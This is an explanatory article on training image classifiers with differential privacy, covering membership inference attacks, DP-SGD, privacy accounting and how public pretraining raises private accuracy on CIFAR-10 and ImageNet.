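# Public Pretraining Data in Differentially Private Image Classification

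## What does it mean to train an image classifier with differential privacy?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one input record. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "enlarged heart" to a picture. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using thousands or millions of labelled examples. Training with DP adds a calibrated amount of randomness to this process, so that someone who inspects the finished weights can learn only a limited amount about whether a particular image was among the examples. The randomness reduces accuracy, often by a great deal. The best private classifiers recover much of the lost accuracy by training first on other images, called public data, which the privacy guarantee does not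 cover.

### How ordinary classifiers leak

Such a limit is needed because models trained without one can be attacked. A network tends to be more confident about pictures from its training set than about new ones, so an attacker who already has a picture can use the difference to work out whether it was in the set. This attack, called membership inference, does little harm if the pictures show trucks, but it reveals a diagnosis if the training set consists of patients with one disease.

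Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built the attack that is still the standard test of whether a model reveals which pictures it was trained on. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, half with the picture in question and half without it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to the confidence scores of each half and checks which curve better explains the target model's score. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of members the attack identified while mislabeling only 0.1% of non-members as members, because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty does more damage than one that is right about everybody slightly more than half the time. The attack identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, which has the same number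 of pictures in a hundred classes.

Those models were easier to attack than they needed to be. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and identified 10.3% of members at the same error rate. Standard measures against overfitting (fitting the training set too closely) cut that to 2.7%, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, cut it to 0.5%. When the attack on the pretrained models used a threshold that a real attacker could set, and one candidate in ten was a true member, about 71% of the images it flagged as members were members. Neither pretraining nor the measures against overfitting guarantee a limit on how well a future attack could do, and Carlini and colleagues note that stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences that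 came without a proof.

Some attacks reconstruct the training images themselves. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, showed that an attacker who knows every training example but one can reconstruct the missing one from the model's weights. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, dropped that strong assumption. Their attacker knows only the released weights, the training recipe, the size of the training set and the general kind of image in it. They took pretrained classifiers, trained new final layers on 10 to 40 images, and trained a second network to reconstruct images from the weights. Depending on the experiment, the attack produced a close match to a real training image in 35% to 65% of trials, with false matches in 1% to 10%. These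 small private sets were vulnerable despite the pretraining. Differentially private training could protect them, but privacy strong enough to stop the attack reduced accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

### The definition

Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning that they are identical except for one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

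Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S can be anything an attacker might look for, such as all the weight settings that make the classifier unusually sure about one person's X-ray. Either dataset can be D, so the inequality holds in both directions. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), neighbouring datasets are identical except that one contains an extra image and its label. Some later papers instead replace one record with another. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong at the same ε, so two values of ε are comparable only when they use the same definition of neighbours.

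The main part of the privacy budget, ε, limits how much one image can change the probability of any result. Leaving δ aside, the probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, so a result with a 1% chance without the image has at most a 2.7% chance with it. At ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000, so one image could make a one-in-3,000 result nearly certain.

The same arithmetic bounds membership inference. According to a proposition in *That which we call private* (2019), an attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can therefore catch at most about 0.27% of members at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which doesn't limit the attacker because no rate can exceed 100%. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*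 (2024) gives a bound for an attacker who initially thinks membership is as likely as not. With δ = 0, this attacker guesses correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

The formal guarantee at ε = 8, then, rules out very little. Yet models trained with large ε do resist the attacks that people actually carry out, and the 2024 paper tries to explain why. Part of the reason is that Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who knows the whole training procedure, reads the weights and may even control all the other training examples, whereas real attackers have less knowledge and control. Ponomareva and colleagues accordingly call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and advise that anything above 10 needs other evidence, such as tests against real attacks. Anyone who relies on a classifier with ε = 8 is relying partly on experience with attacks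 as well as on the theorem. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote official guidance on judging such privacy claims for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The other number, δ, is a small allowance for failure. In the worst case, a procedure could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ, which would expose δn records on average in a dataset of n. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n, but practice is looser. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) recommends the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives δ = 10⁻⁵ and a worst-case average of half an exposed record. The looser choice does less harm than it seems to, because the guarantee provided by the noise in private training degrades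 gradually instead of failing all at once.

A "record" may also be a single image rather than a person. If one patient contributes k images, a guarantee of (ε, δ) per image weakens to (kε, ke^(kε)δ) per patient. With three X-rays from one patient, ε = 1 becomes ε = 3 and δ is multiplied by about 60. If ε = 8, it becomes ε = 24 and δ is multiplied by tens of billions.

### One step of DP-SGD

Nearly all private classifiers come out of one algorithm, DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it. It modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary way to train a network. SGD takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the error fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way. DP-SGD does the following at each step:

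1. Sample a batch. Each of the N private images enters with probability L/N, independently of the others, so the batch holds L images on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each image in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and one five times too long shrinks to a fifth.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
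5. Divide by L to get a noisy average, and move the weights against it by a distance that the learning rate sets.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one image changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without it, a single unusual image could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Because the noise has standard deviation σC, the protection depends on σ and not on C. The choice of C still affects accuracy, since a small C discards information from large gradients and a large C adds more noise. Increasing the batch size L reduces the noise in the average gradient, because the noise added to the sum stays the same. With σ = 4 and a batch of 500, the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation 0.008C.

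Each image's gradient must be clipped before averaging, which standard software is not designed to do. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports a slowdown of 10 to 30 times per pass over the data. Ponomareva and colleagues report a slowdown of only 25% with newer tools, so the difference depends heavily on the implementation. The network's design also has to change, because batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each image's signals using statistics of the whole batch, lets one image affect the gradients of the others. Private classifiers therefore commonly use group normalization, which works within a single image.

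### Adding up the cost

A training run has thousands of steps, and each one uses the private images. Under DP's composition rule, procedures that are private individually remain private together, but with a higher total privacy loss. In the simplest version of the rule, the ε's and δ's add. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) likens this to dividing a sum of money among the parts of a system, where more for one part leaves less for the rest. With simple addition, 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each would come to ε = 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

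A privacy accountant uses the noise level σ, the sampling rate L/N, the number of steps and a chosen δ to calculate a much smaller total ε than adding up the guarantees for each step would give. The total is smaller partly because any given image is absent from most batches and the attacker does not know which ones, so random sampling adds privacy. The privacy loss at each step is also random, sometimes large and sometimes small or negative, so it is rarely large at every step. Abadi and colleagues defined this loss as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed result under D and under D′. Their "moments accountant" bounds the moments of the loss, which add up from step to step, and converts the total into ε and δ at the end. The resulting ε grows with the square root of the number of steps.

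For 10,000 steps with a 1% sampling rate, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The noise and the weights are the same in both cases, but the tighter proof lowers the guaranteed factor from about 11,000 to about 3.5. Later methods make the calculation essentially exact. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that switching accountants can look like an improvement in the training method, and they ask authors to name the accountant they used. A reported ε can also be too low for two reasons. Accountants typically assume the independent sampling of step 1, but many programs shuffle the images and split them into batches. Trial runs to choose a learning rate or a clipping length also use the private images, so a full account includes them.

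After training, the model's owner can publish the weights, average several saved versions or answer unlimited queries without increasing ε. This follows from a property called post-processing, which means that no computation on the output of a private procedure can weaken its guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the private data again. The property covers the weights because they are computed from the noisy gradients.

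### Where public data enter

The original DP-SGD algorithm starts from random weights, but its privacy proof doesn't depend on their randomness. The proof requires only that the starting weights be the same whether the private set is D or D′, which holds for any weights not derived from the private images. Training can therefore start from a network pretrained on millions of other images, and the same noise, sampling rate and number of steps give the same ε as they would from a random start.

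The guarantee covers only the private images. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, stress that the images used for pretraining get no privacy protection and that the finished model may still memorize and leak them. The analyst decides which images count as public. In an interview with AIhub (2024), Kamath defined public data as data "not subject to privacy constraints", which leaves open who makes that decision, and whether images scraped from the web qualify is disputed. The formal argument also fails if the pretraining set includes private images. A team that tries ten pretrained networks on its private data and keeps the best also has to account for that choice, because it depends on the private data.

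Training from scratch uses no public data. This category includes training on features from a ScatterNet, a fixed, hand-designed feature extractor that is not itself trained. The other approaches start with public pretraining, which is ordinary training without noise, and differ in how much of the network they then adjust on the private images. In a linear probe, the pretrained network stays frozen and turns each image into a list of features, and private training fits only a final layer on top. With 2,048 features and ten classes, that layer has about 20,000 weights, while the network below it has tens of millions. The problem is also convex, meaning that every local minimum is a global minimum, so private methods other than DP-SGD apply. Full fine-tuning continues to train every weight with DP-SGD, which takes more computation.

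Zero-shot classification uses no private training images, so ε = 0. It usually relies on a model such as CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures to map an image and its matching text to nearby points. To classify a new picture, the program compares it with the name of each class and picks the closest match. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend reporting zero-shot accuracy beside private results, because a method with ε = 1 achieves little if it is less accurate than a zero-shot model.

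The same few datasets recur throughout this research, some of them as private data in one experiment and public data in another.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, dog and airplane | Private |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 types of everyday object | Private or public |
| JFT-300M | About 300 million labelled images, internal to Google | Public |
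| LAION-2B | About two billion captioned images scraped from the web | Public |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, labelled for five conditions | Private |
| EyePACS | 88,702 photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 4 for eye damage due to diabetes | Private |

"Public" is a technical term here, since JFT-300M counts as public even though Google has never released it. CheXpert and EyePACS are available to researchers, but Mokhtari and colleagues chose them as stand-ins for the medical records that a hospital would want to protect.

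## How much accuracy does public pretraining add on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with and without public pretraining on ImageNet. At ε = 1, test accuracy was about 57% when training from scratch and about 95% with pretraining. At ε = 8, the figures were 81% and 97%. The gain is larger under stricter privacy guarantees, and larger still when ImageNet is the private dataset. It also depends on the baseline, since classifiers trained from scratch have improved substantially since 2021.

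Accuracy here means the share of test images whose top predicted class is correct. Most CIFAR-10 results use δ = 10⁻⁵ and most ImageNet results use δ of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so results at the same ε are roughly comparable within each dataset.

### Training from scratch

In 2021 the best private classifiers without public data were small. DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping holds each image's gradient to the same maximum length. Many researchers therefore concluded that large networks would do badly. Tramèr and Boneh (2021) avoided the problem by computing features with a ScatterNet, which has no weights to learn, and training a small private classifier on those features. They reached 60.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 67.2% at ε = 2 and 69.3% at ε = 3. The method does well at small ε because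 the classifier needs few updates, but the features cannot adapt to the images. De and colleagues reported that its accuracy reaches at most about 71%, even without noise.

De and colleagues instead took an ordinary large network, a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, and changed how DP-SGD trained it. Their starting point had no batch normalization, used batches of 256 images and reached 50.8% at ε = 8 on 5,000 training images that they had held out. They then made five changes, each on top of the last:

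- Group normalization raised accuracy to 66.3%.
- Batches of 4,096 images raised it to 70.0%.
- Weight standardization, which rescales the weights feeding each output of a convolutional layer, raised it to 71.2%.
- Augmentation multiplicity, which uses 16 altered copies of each image per step, raised it to 78.4%.
- Parameter averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average over training, raised it to 79.7%.

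Data augmentation normally shows a network one randomly cropped or mirrored copy of each image per step. This helps nearly every non-private classifier, but it lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, probably because it makes the gradient more variable. Using more copies would reduce that variability, but clipping each copy's gradient separately would make the privacy loss grow with the number of copies. De and colleagues instead average the gradients of all copies of an image and then clip the average. Each image still contributes one vector of limited length, so the privacy loss doesn't increase. Parameter averaging doesn't increase it either, because it is post-processing.

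On the official test, they reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, training on all 50,000 images with batches of 16,384 and 32 copies of each image. The best earlier result at a similar budget was 71.7%. Soon afterwards, Klause and colleagues added another normalization step to the same techniques and reached 82.5%.

The large network loses its advantage at strict budgets. At ε = 1, De and colleagues' 40-layer network reached 56.4% and their shallower 16-layer network reached 56.8%. Later papers differ on which figure they quote because the paper's summary table lists the 56.8% beside the 40-layer network's results for larger budgets. Both figures are below the ScatterNet's 60.3%, and the 40-layer network overtakes the ScatterNet only at ε = 3.

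ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes instead of ten. Training from scratch, Kurakin and colleagues (2022) had reached less than 7% accuracy at a loose privacy budget of ε = 13.2. De and colleagues reached 32.4% at ε = 8 with NF-ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed to work without batch normalization.

Reproducing that run takes 32 high-end graphics processors and four days, which makes it impractical to try many settings. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found a cheaper way to search. They noticed that once the noise level σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on a single quantity η, given by

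η² = q²S / 2σ²,

where q is the sampling rate and S the number of steps. To a good approximation, ε = η² + 2η√ln(1/δ). With δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, for example, η = 0.95 gives ε ≈ 8. Dividing the batch size and σ by the same number leaves η unchanged and changes accuracy only in a predictable way, but it cuts the computation by that number. Sander and colleagues therefore searched for good settings with batches of 128 on one processor. The noise in these small runs is far too low to give a meaningful guarantee, so they served only as rehearsals for one expensive private run.

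Their rerun of De and colleagues' recipe reached 30.2%, a little below the published 32.4%. Better choices of learning rate, averaging and augmentation raised this to 36.1%. Doubling the batch to 32,768 and cutting steps from 72,000 to 18,000 raised it further, to 39.2%. Neither group counted the search for settings toward the privacy budget, so the true ε is somewhat higher than stated. De and colleagues also did not count it in their pretraining experiments, so the omission affects both sides of the comparison.

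Sander and colleagues also measured the effect of more private data. With the noise, batch size and number of steps held fixed, training on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 71.1% accuracy at ε = 13.7, and training on all 50,000 gave 74.0% at ε = 7.1. The privacy guarantee is stronger with more images because each one appears in a smaller share of the batches. An organization with a very large private collection may therefore need public images less than one with a small collection.

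### Random patterns instead of public photographs

Some of the benefit of pretraining doesn't require real pictures. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) generated abstract images with an untrained StyleGAN, an image-generating network. No photographs went into these images, so they raise no privacy concerns. The researchers then trained a network on them with contrastive learning, which uses no labels and rewards the network for giving similar features to altered copies of the same image.

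Private training then spent a small part of the privacy budget on a linear probe and the rest on full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 this gave 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1 and 85.3% at ε = 8, compared with 56.8% and 79.5% for the same 16-layer network in De and colleagues' experiments. Both phases matter. Full fine-tuning alone reached 69.0% at ε = 1. A linear probe alone reached 57.1% at the very strict budget of ε = 0.1, but it stalls at about 74% however large the budget, because the features come from patterns that look nothing like cats or airplanes.

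Pretraining on random patterns helps mainly when training is noisy. Tang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by 2.7% without noise and by 12.5% with the noise that ε = 1 requires. At ε = 1, their accuracy was about the same as that of Nasr and colleagues, who treated 4% of the CIFAR-10 images as public and reached 72.1%.

On ImageNet, Tang and colleagues trained only a final layer, using features from a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that others had pretrained on computer-generated patterns. An ordinary linear probe reached about 33% accuracy at ε = 8. Adding features from the network's intermediate layers, and centring them with a privately estimated mean, raised this to 39.39%, and the same method reached 26.54% at ε = 1. The 39.39% is only negligibly higher than Sander and colleagues' 39.2%, but a run took a little over five hours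 on one processor.

Tang and colleagues describe their results as training from scratch, which is fair in that they use no real public data. But the network doesn't start from random weights, so it is useful to distinguish these results from both training from scratch and pretraining on photographs.

### From-scratch results since 2024

Much of the newer work is on improving the optimizer, the rule that turns noisy gradients into weight updates. An optimizer that uses only these gradients adds no privacy loss because its updates are post-processing.

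Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025), in *DP-MicroAdam*, adapted Adam, the most common optimizer in non-private training. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight based on the size of its past gradients, but DP noise swamps those estimates. At each step, DP-MicroAdam updates only the coordinates with the largest values, around 1% of them, and accumulates the rest in a buffer until they are large enough to use. It reached 38.1% on ImageNet at ε = 8 without tuning the clipping length, below the 39.2% from Sander and colleagues that Hudişteanu and colleagues name as the best result. On CIFAR-10, it reached 71.4% at ε = 8 with the 16-layer Wide-ResNet, against 71.0% for DP-SGD in their own comparison, but De and colleagues had reached 79.5% with that network in 2022.

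*DiSK* (2024) presents an optimizer that predicts each gradient from the previous ones and corrects the prediction with the new noisy measurement. It reached 36.89% accuracy on ImageNet, at the same privacy budget as the run by De and colleagues used for comparison. The paper calls this the state of the art, although Sander and colleagues had already reached higher accuracy.

*Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) replaces each layer's noisy gradient matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which keeps the directions but makes them all equally strong. A layer's gradient concentrates its energy in a few directions, while DP noise spreads evenly over all of them. In one layer, the noise for ε = 4 raised the effective number of directions from 6 to 483. The method works only if the batch is large enough for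 the real directions to stand out, which on CIFAR-10 meant about 1,024 images or more. With smaller batches it amplifies the noise. Its best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 4 was 50.3%, far below the 73.5% that De and colleagues reached at the same budget in 2022.

These optimizers improve on the baselines their developers chose and may well be useful additions to a full training recipe. They have not replaced the 2022 recipe, whose gains came largely from huge batches, many augmented copies of each image and careful tuning.

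Public pretraining is much more accurate, but Zhang and Xie (2026) argue in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* that clinical records, rare diseases and company data often have no public counterpart that is both safe to use and similar enough to help. They found that the top 10% of coordinates held 86.4% of the gradient's energy. Their method uses a short private warm-up to identify such coordinates and then trains only those, so the remaining weights receive no noise. The reduction in noise has to outweigh the loss of useful signal from the frozen weights, and Zhang and Xie found the largest benefits when they trained few coordinates and the warm-up had identified them well.

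### A result that protects only the images

Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) appear to close most of the gap without pretraining. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with De and colleagues' 56.4%, and 88.17% at ε = 4. They describe their results as a new state of the art for training from scratch.

The two figures come with different privacy guarantees. DP-SGD protects both the image and its label, while Rao and colleagues protect only the image and treat the label as public. They acknowledge that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger, and they suggest uses for the weaker kind, such as X-rays whose diagnoses are already in public health registries. In many medical datasets, though, the diagnosis is the most sensitive part of the record. Accuracies obtained with public labels belong in a separate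 category, alongside other methods that make the same assumption, such as Monir and Ghinita (2024), which reached 78.37% at ε = 4.

As it stands, the privacy proof also doesn't establish that the training satisfies ε = 1, even for the images alone. In ordinary training, a classifier turns each image into a list of class probabilities, and the error in those probabilities is used to compute the gradient. Rao and colleagues replace the probabilities with a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to one. They don't clip the gradients or add noise to them. Their proof treats everything after the random draw as post-processing, but post-processing doesn't cover computations that use the private image again. Computing the gradient does use it again, because the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's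 input, and the first layer's input is the raw image.

### Pretraining on real photographs

Abadi and colleagues introduced the current form of DP-SGD in 2016, and in the same work they pretrained on CIFAR-100 as public data before training privately on CIFAR-10. By 2021, Yu and colleagues had reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with a pretrained network.

De and colleagues pretrained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 then gave 94.8% at ε = 1, 95.4% at ε = 2, 96.1% at ε = 4 and 96.6% at ε = 8. (Their summary table lists 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8.) A linear probe on the same network did slightly worse, rising from 93.1% at ε = 1 to 94.2% at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, the linear probe was better at ε = 1, by 70.3% to 67.4%, but full fine-tuning was better at every larger budget, because training all the weights well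 requires a large enough budget.

The pretrained network was larger than the ones trained from scratch, so part of the difference could come from size. De and colleagues also pretrained the 40-layer network. At ε = 8, it reached 81.4% from scratch and 95.6% after pretraining. Without privacy or pretraining, the same design reaches a little over 95%. So for this network, public pretraining made up for all the accuracy lost to privacy at ε = 8.

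For private training on ImageNet, the researchers needed a larger public set and used Google's internal collections JFT-300M and JFT-4B, the latter with 4 billion labelled images. They first removed exact and near copies of ImageNet pictures, since a private image that also appears in the pretraining set has no protection. In an early version of the paper, they had removed copies of the ImageNet validation images but not of the training images, so they had to repeat their experiments. Several results improved, probably because the cleaning also removed low-quality pictures.

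The fairest comparison on ImageNet uses the same network, NF-ResNet-50, with and without pretraining. From scratch it reached 32.4% at ε = 8. After pretraining on JFT-300M, a linear probe alone reached 75.4%. The choice of public data also matters. Kurakin and colleagues reached 47.8% at ε = 10 after pretraining on Places-365, a much smaller collection of scenes. With a larger network and JFT-4B, De and colleagues reached 84.4% at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8. The same pretrained network reached 88.5% when fine-tuned without DP.

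In these ImageNet experiments, training only the last layer worked slightly better than training the whole network. It also takes little compute, because the features of each image need computing only once. In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022) could therefore use methods that would take far too much compute for a full network.

The usual way to train a final layer is logistic regression with DP-SGD. Each image then affects the weights of every class, so the noise has to hide a contribution to all 1,000 of them. Mehta and colleagues found that least squares, which fits the layer by solving a system of linear equations, needs much less noise. For class j the solution is

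θⱼ = (Aⱼ + αG + λI)⁻¹ bⱼ.

Here bⱼ is the sum of the feature vectors x of the images in class j, Aⱼ is the sum of xxᵀ over the same images, and G is the sum of xxᵀ over all images. α and λ are settings, and I is the identity matrix. Each image affects only G, which all 1,000 classes share, and the A and b of its own class. The researchers add noise to each of these sums once and then solve the equations, so the noise doesn't grow with the number of classes. Logistic regression is more accurate than least squares without privacy but less accurate with it, particularly below ε = 1.

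Their final method, DP-FC, combines the two by running logistic regression with a noisy copy of G to guide the size and direction of each step. On features from a network pretrained on JFT, it reached 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and 86.8% on ImageNet at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it reached 98.9% and 88.0%, compared with 98.9% and 88.9% for the best results without privacy.

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) used DP-SGD to fine-tune a network of 947 million weights, pretrained on 4 billion images from JFT, Google's proprietary collection. It reached 86.8% on ImageNet at ε = 1 and 88.5% at ε = 8, which is 1.4 points below the same network fine-tuned without privacy. With Places-365 as the private dataset, a network pretrained on JFT reached 58.2% at ε = 8, and one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million publicly available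 images, reached 56.6%. Researchers without access to JFT can therefore still get most of the benefit on that task.

More recent work suggests that the pretrained network matters more than the private algorithm that adapts it. Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. With DP-MicroAdam, the smallest reached 92.5% accuracy and the largest 97.1%. The three private methods they compared differed by at most 1.5 points at any one size.

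Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, trained a classifier non-privately on synthetic data generated by a private procedure. They used CLIP's image encoder to turn each image into a list of 768 features, then used private algorithms to cluster these lists and estimate each cluster's centre and spread. They sampled synthetic feature lists from the clusters and trained a small two-layer network on them. Because the synthetic data come from a private procedure, their owner can train any number of models on them without further privacy loss. Zhou and colleagues report the best accuracy on standard datasets, which surprised them because they expected generating data for many purposes to be harder than training one classifier. On CIFAR-10, however, there is little room to improve on Mehta and colleagues, whose accuracy at ε = 1 was within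 0.1 points of their own non-private result.

### The gap at each privacy budget

The table gives test accuracy in percent. A dash means that the experiment did not cover that budget.

| Private data | Public data | Work | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None (ScatterNet) | Tramèr and Boneh | 60.3 | 67.2 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | None | De and colleagues, 40 layers | 56.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
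| CIFAR-10 | Random patterns only | Tang and colleagues | 72.3 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | De and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | JFT | Mehta and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet | None | De and colleagues | – | – | – | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | None | Sander and colleagues | – | – | – | 39.2 |
| ImageNet | Random patterns only | Tang and colleagues | 26.5 | – | – | 39.4 |
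| ImageNet | JFT-4B | De and colleagues | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet | JFT | Mehta and colleagues | 86.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | Berrada and colleagues | 86.8 | – | – | 88.5 |

In De and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ImageNet raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by 38.4 percentage points at ε = 1, 29.5 at ε = 2, 22.6 at ε = 4 and 15.2 at ε = 8. The gain is larger at smaller ε almost entirely because the networks trained from scratch lose 25 points between ε = 8 and ε = 1, while the pretrained network loses less than 2.

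The gain from public pretraining is smaller against a stronger baseline, but it is still larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 8. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on ImageNet adds 22.5 percentage points of accuracy over Tang and colleagues' random patterns at ε = 1 and 11.3 points at ε = 8. With ImageNet as the private dataset, Berrada and colleagues' accuracy is 60 points higher than Tang and colleagues' at ε = 1 and 49 points higher at ε = 8. Both benchmarks favour pretraining because the public photographs show the same kinds of everyday object as the private ones.

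On ImageNet at ε = 8, Sander and colleagues' network misclassifies 60.8% of images, 4.6 times the 13.3% error rate of De and colleagues' pretrained network. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini's position paper puts the difference at "almost 6×", but the accuracies it cites also give a ratio of about 4.6.

The accuracy gap between training with and without public pretraining widens below ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, Tang and colleagues reached 57.1% on CIFAR-10 with a linear probe on random-pattern features, while Mehta and colleagues reached 98.4% with features from JFT. At ε = 0.01, where one image can change the probability of any result by only about 1% (leaving δ aside), Mehta and colleagues still reached 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on ImageNet. That ImageNet accuracy is more than twice the best anyone had reached from scratch at ε = 8.

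## Why does public pretraining help private training more than ordinary training?

Pretraining improves private training much more than ordinary training. In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with models that turn table entries into sentences, measured by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human-written sentences. Starting from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model pretrained on web text, raised the score from 65.73 to 69.46 without privacy and from 24.25 to 63.19 at ε = 8. Similarly, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, pretraining raised the accuracy of De and colleagues' 40-layer network by 14 points at ε = 8, and could have raised it by at most five points without privacy.

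Private training uses noisy gradients and can take only a limited number of steps before the privacy budget runs out. Pretraining makes both constraints less harmful, and the explanations below differ mainly in the mechanism they describe.

### Noise against signal

With B images in a batch and d trainable weights, the noise in DP-SGD's averaged gradient has length about σC√d/B, while the clipped gradient can't be longer than C.

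De and colleagues found that σ ≈ 3 worked best for training a 16-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with batches of 4,096. Taking those values and C = 1:

- A network of 8.9 million weights, the size of their 40-layer network, receives noise of length 2.2, more than twice the longest possible gradient.
- A linear layer that connects 640 features to ten classes has 6,410 weights and receives noise of length 0.06, about a seventeenth of the longest possible gradient.

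Real average gradients are shorter than C because gradients from different images partly cancel, so the true ratios are worse in both cases. With pretraining, a model can classify well even when only the small layer is trained. Ordinary training adds no noise, so it doesn't get this benefit from freezing most of the network.

The calculation exaggerates the harm, though, because it compares lengths and ignores directions. Along any single direction, including that of the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of only 3/4,096, or about 0.0007, whatever the number of weights. Over 2,500 steps, random noise accumulates about 50-fold, while a gradient that kept its direction would accumulate 2,500-fold. The rest of the noise pushes the weights sideways, which matters only where the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) curves upward. For a learning rate a, the noise in one step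 raises the loss by about

½ a² (σC/B)² tr(H),

where tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. Extra weights add little to this sum if the loss is nearly flat along them.

Experiments also show that having more trainable weights does not always make private training less accurate. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020), Tramèr and Boneh found that classifiers on handcrafted features beat deep networks trained from scratch, even when the classifiers had more trainable weights. De and colleagues pretrained two networks on ImageNet, and the one with about four times as many weights did better on CIFAR-10 at every privacy budget. It had also done better on ImageNet, by 62.4% to 57.4%, and in all their experiments the network that did better on the public task also did better after private fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all of the larger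 network's weights beat a linear probe at every privacy budget, although the noise vector was about 75 times as long.

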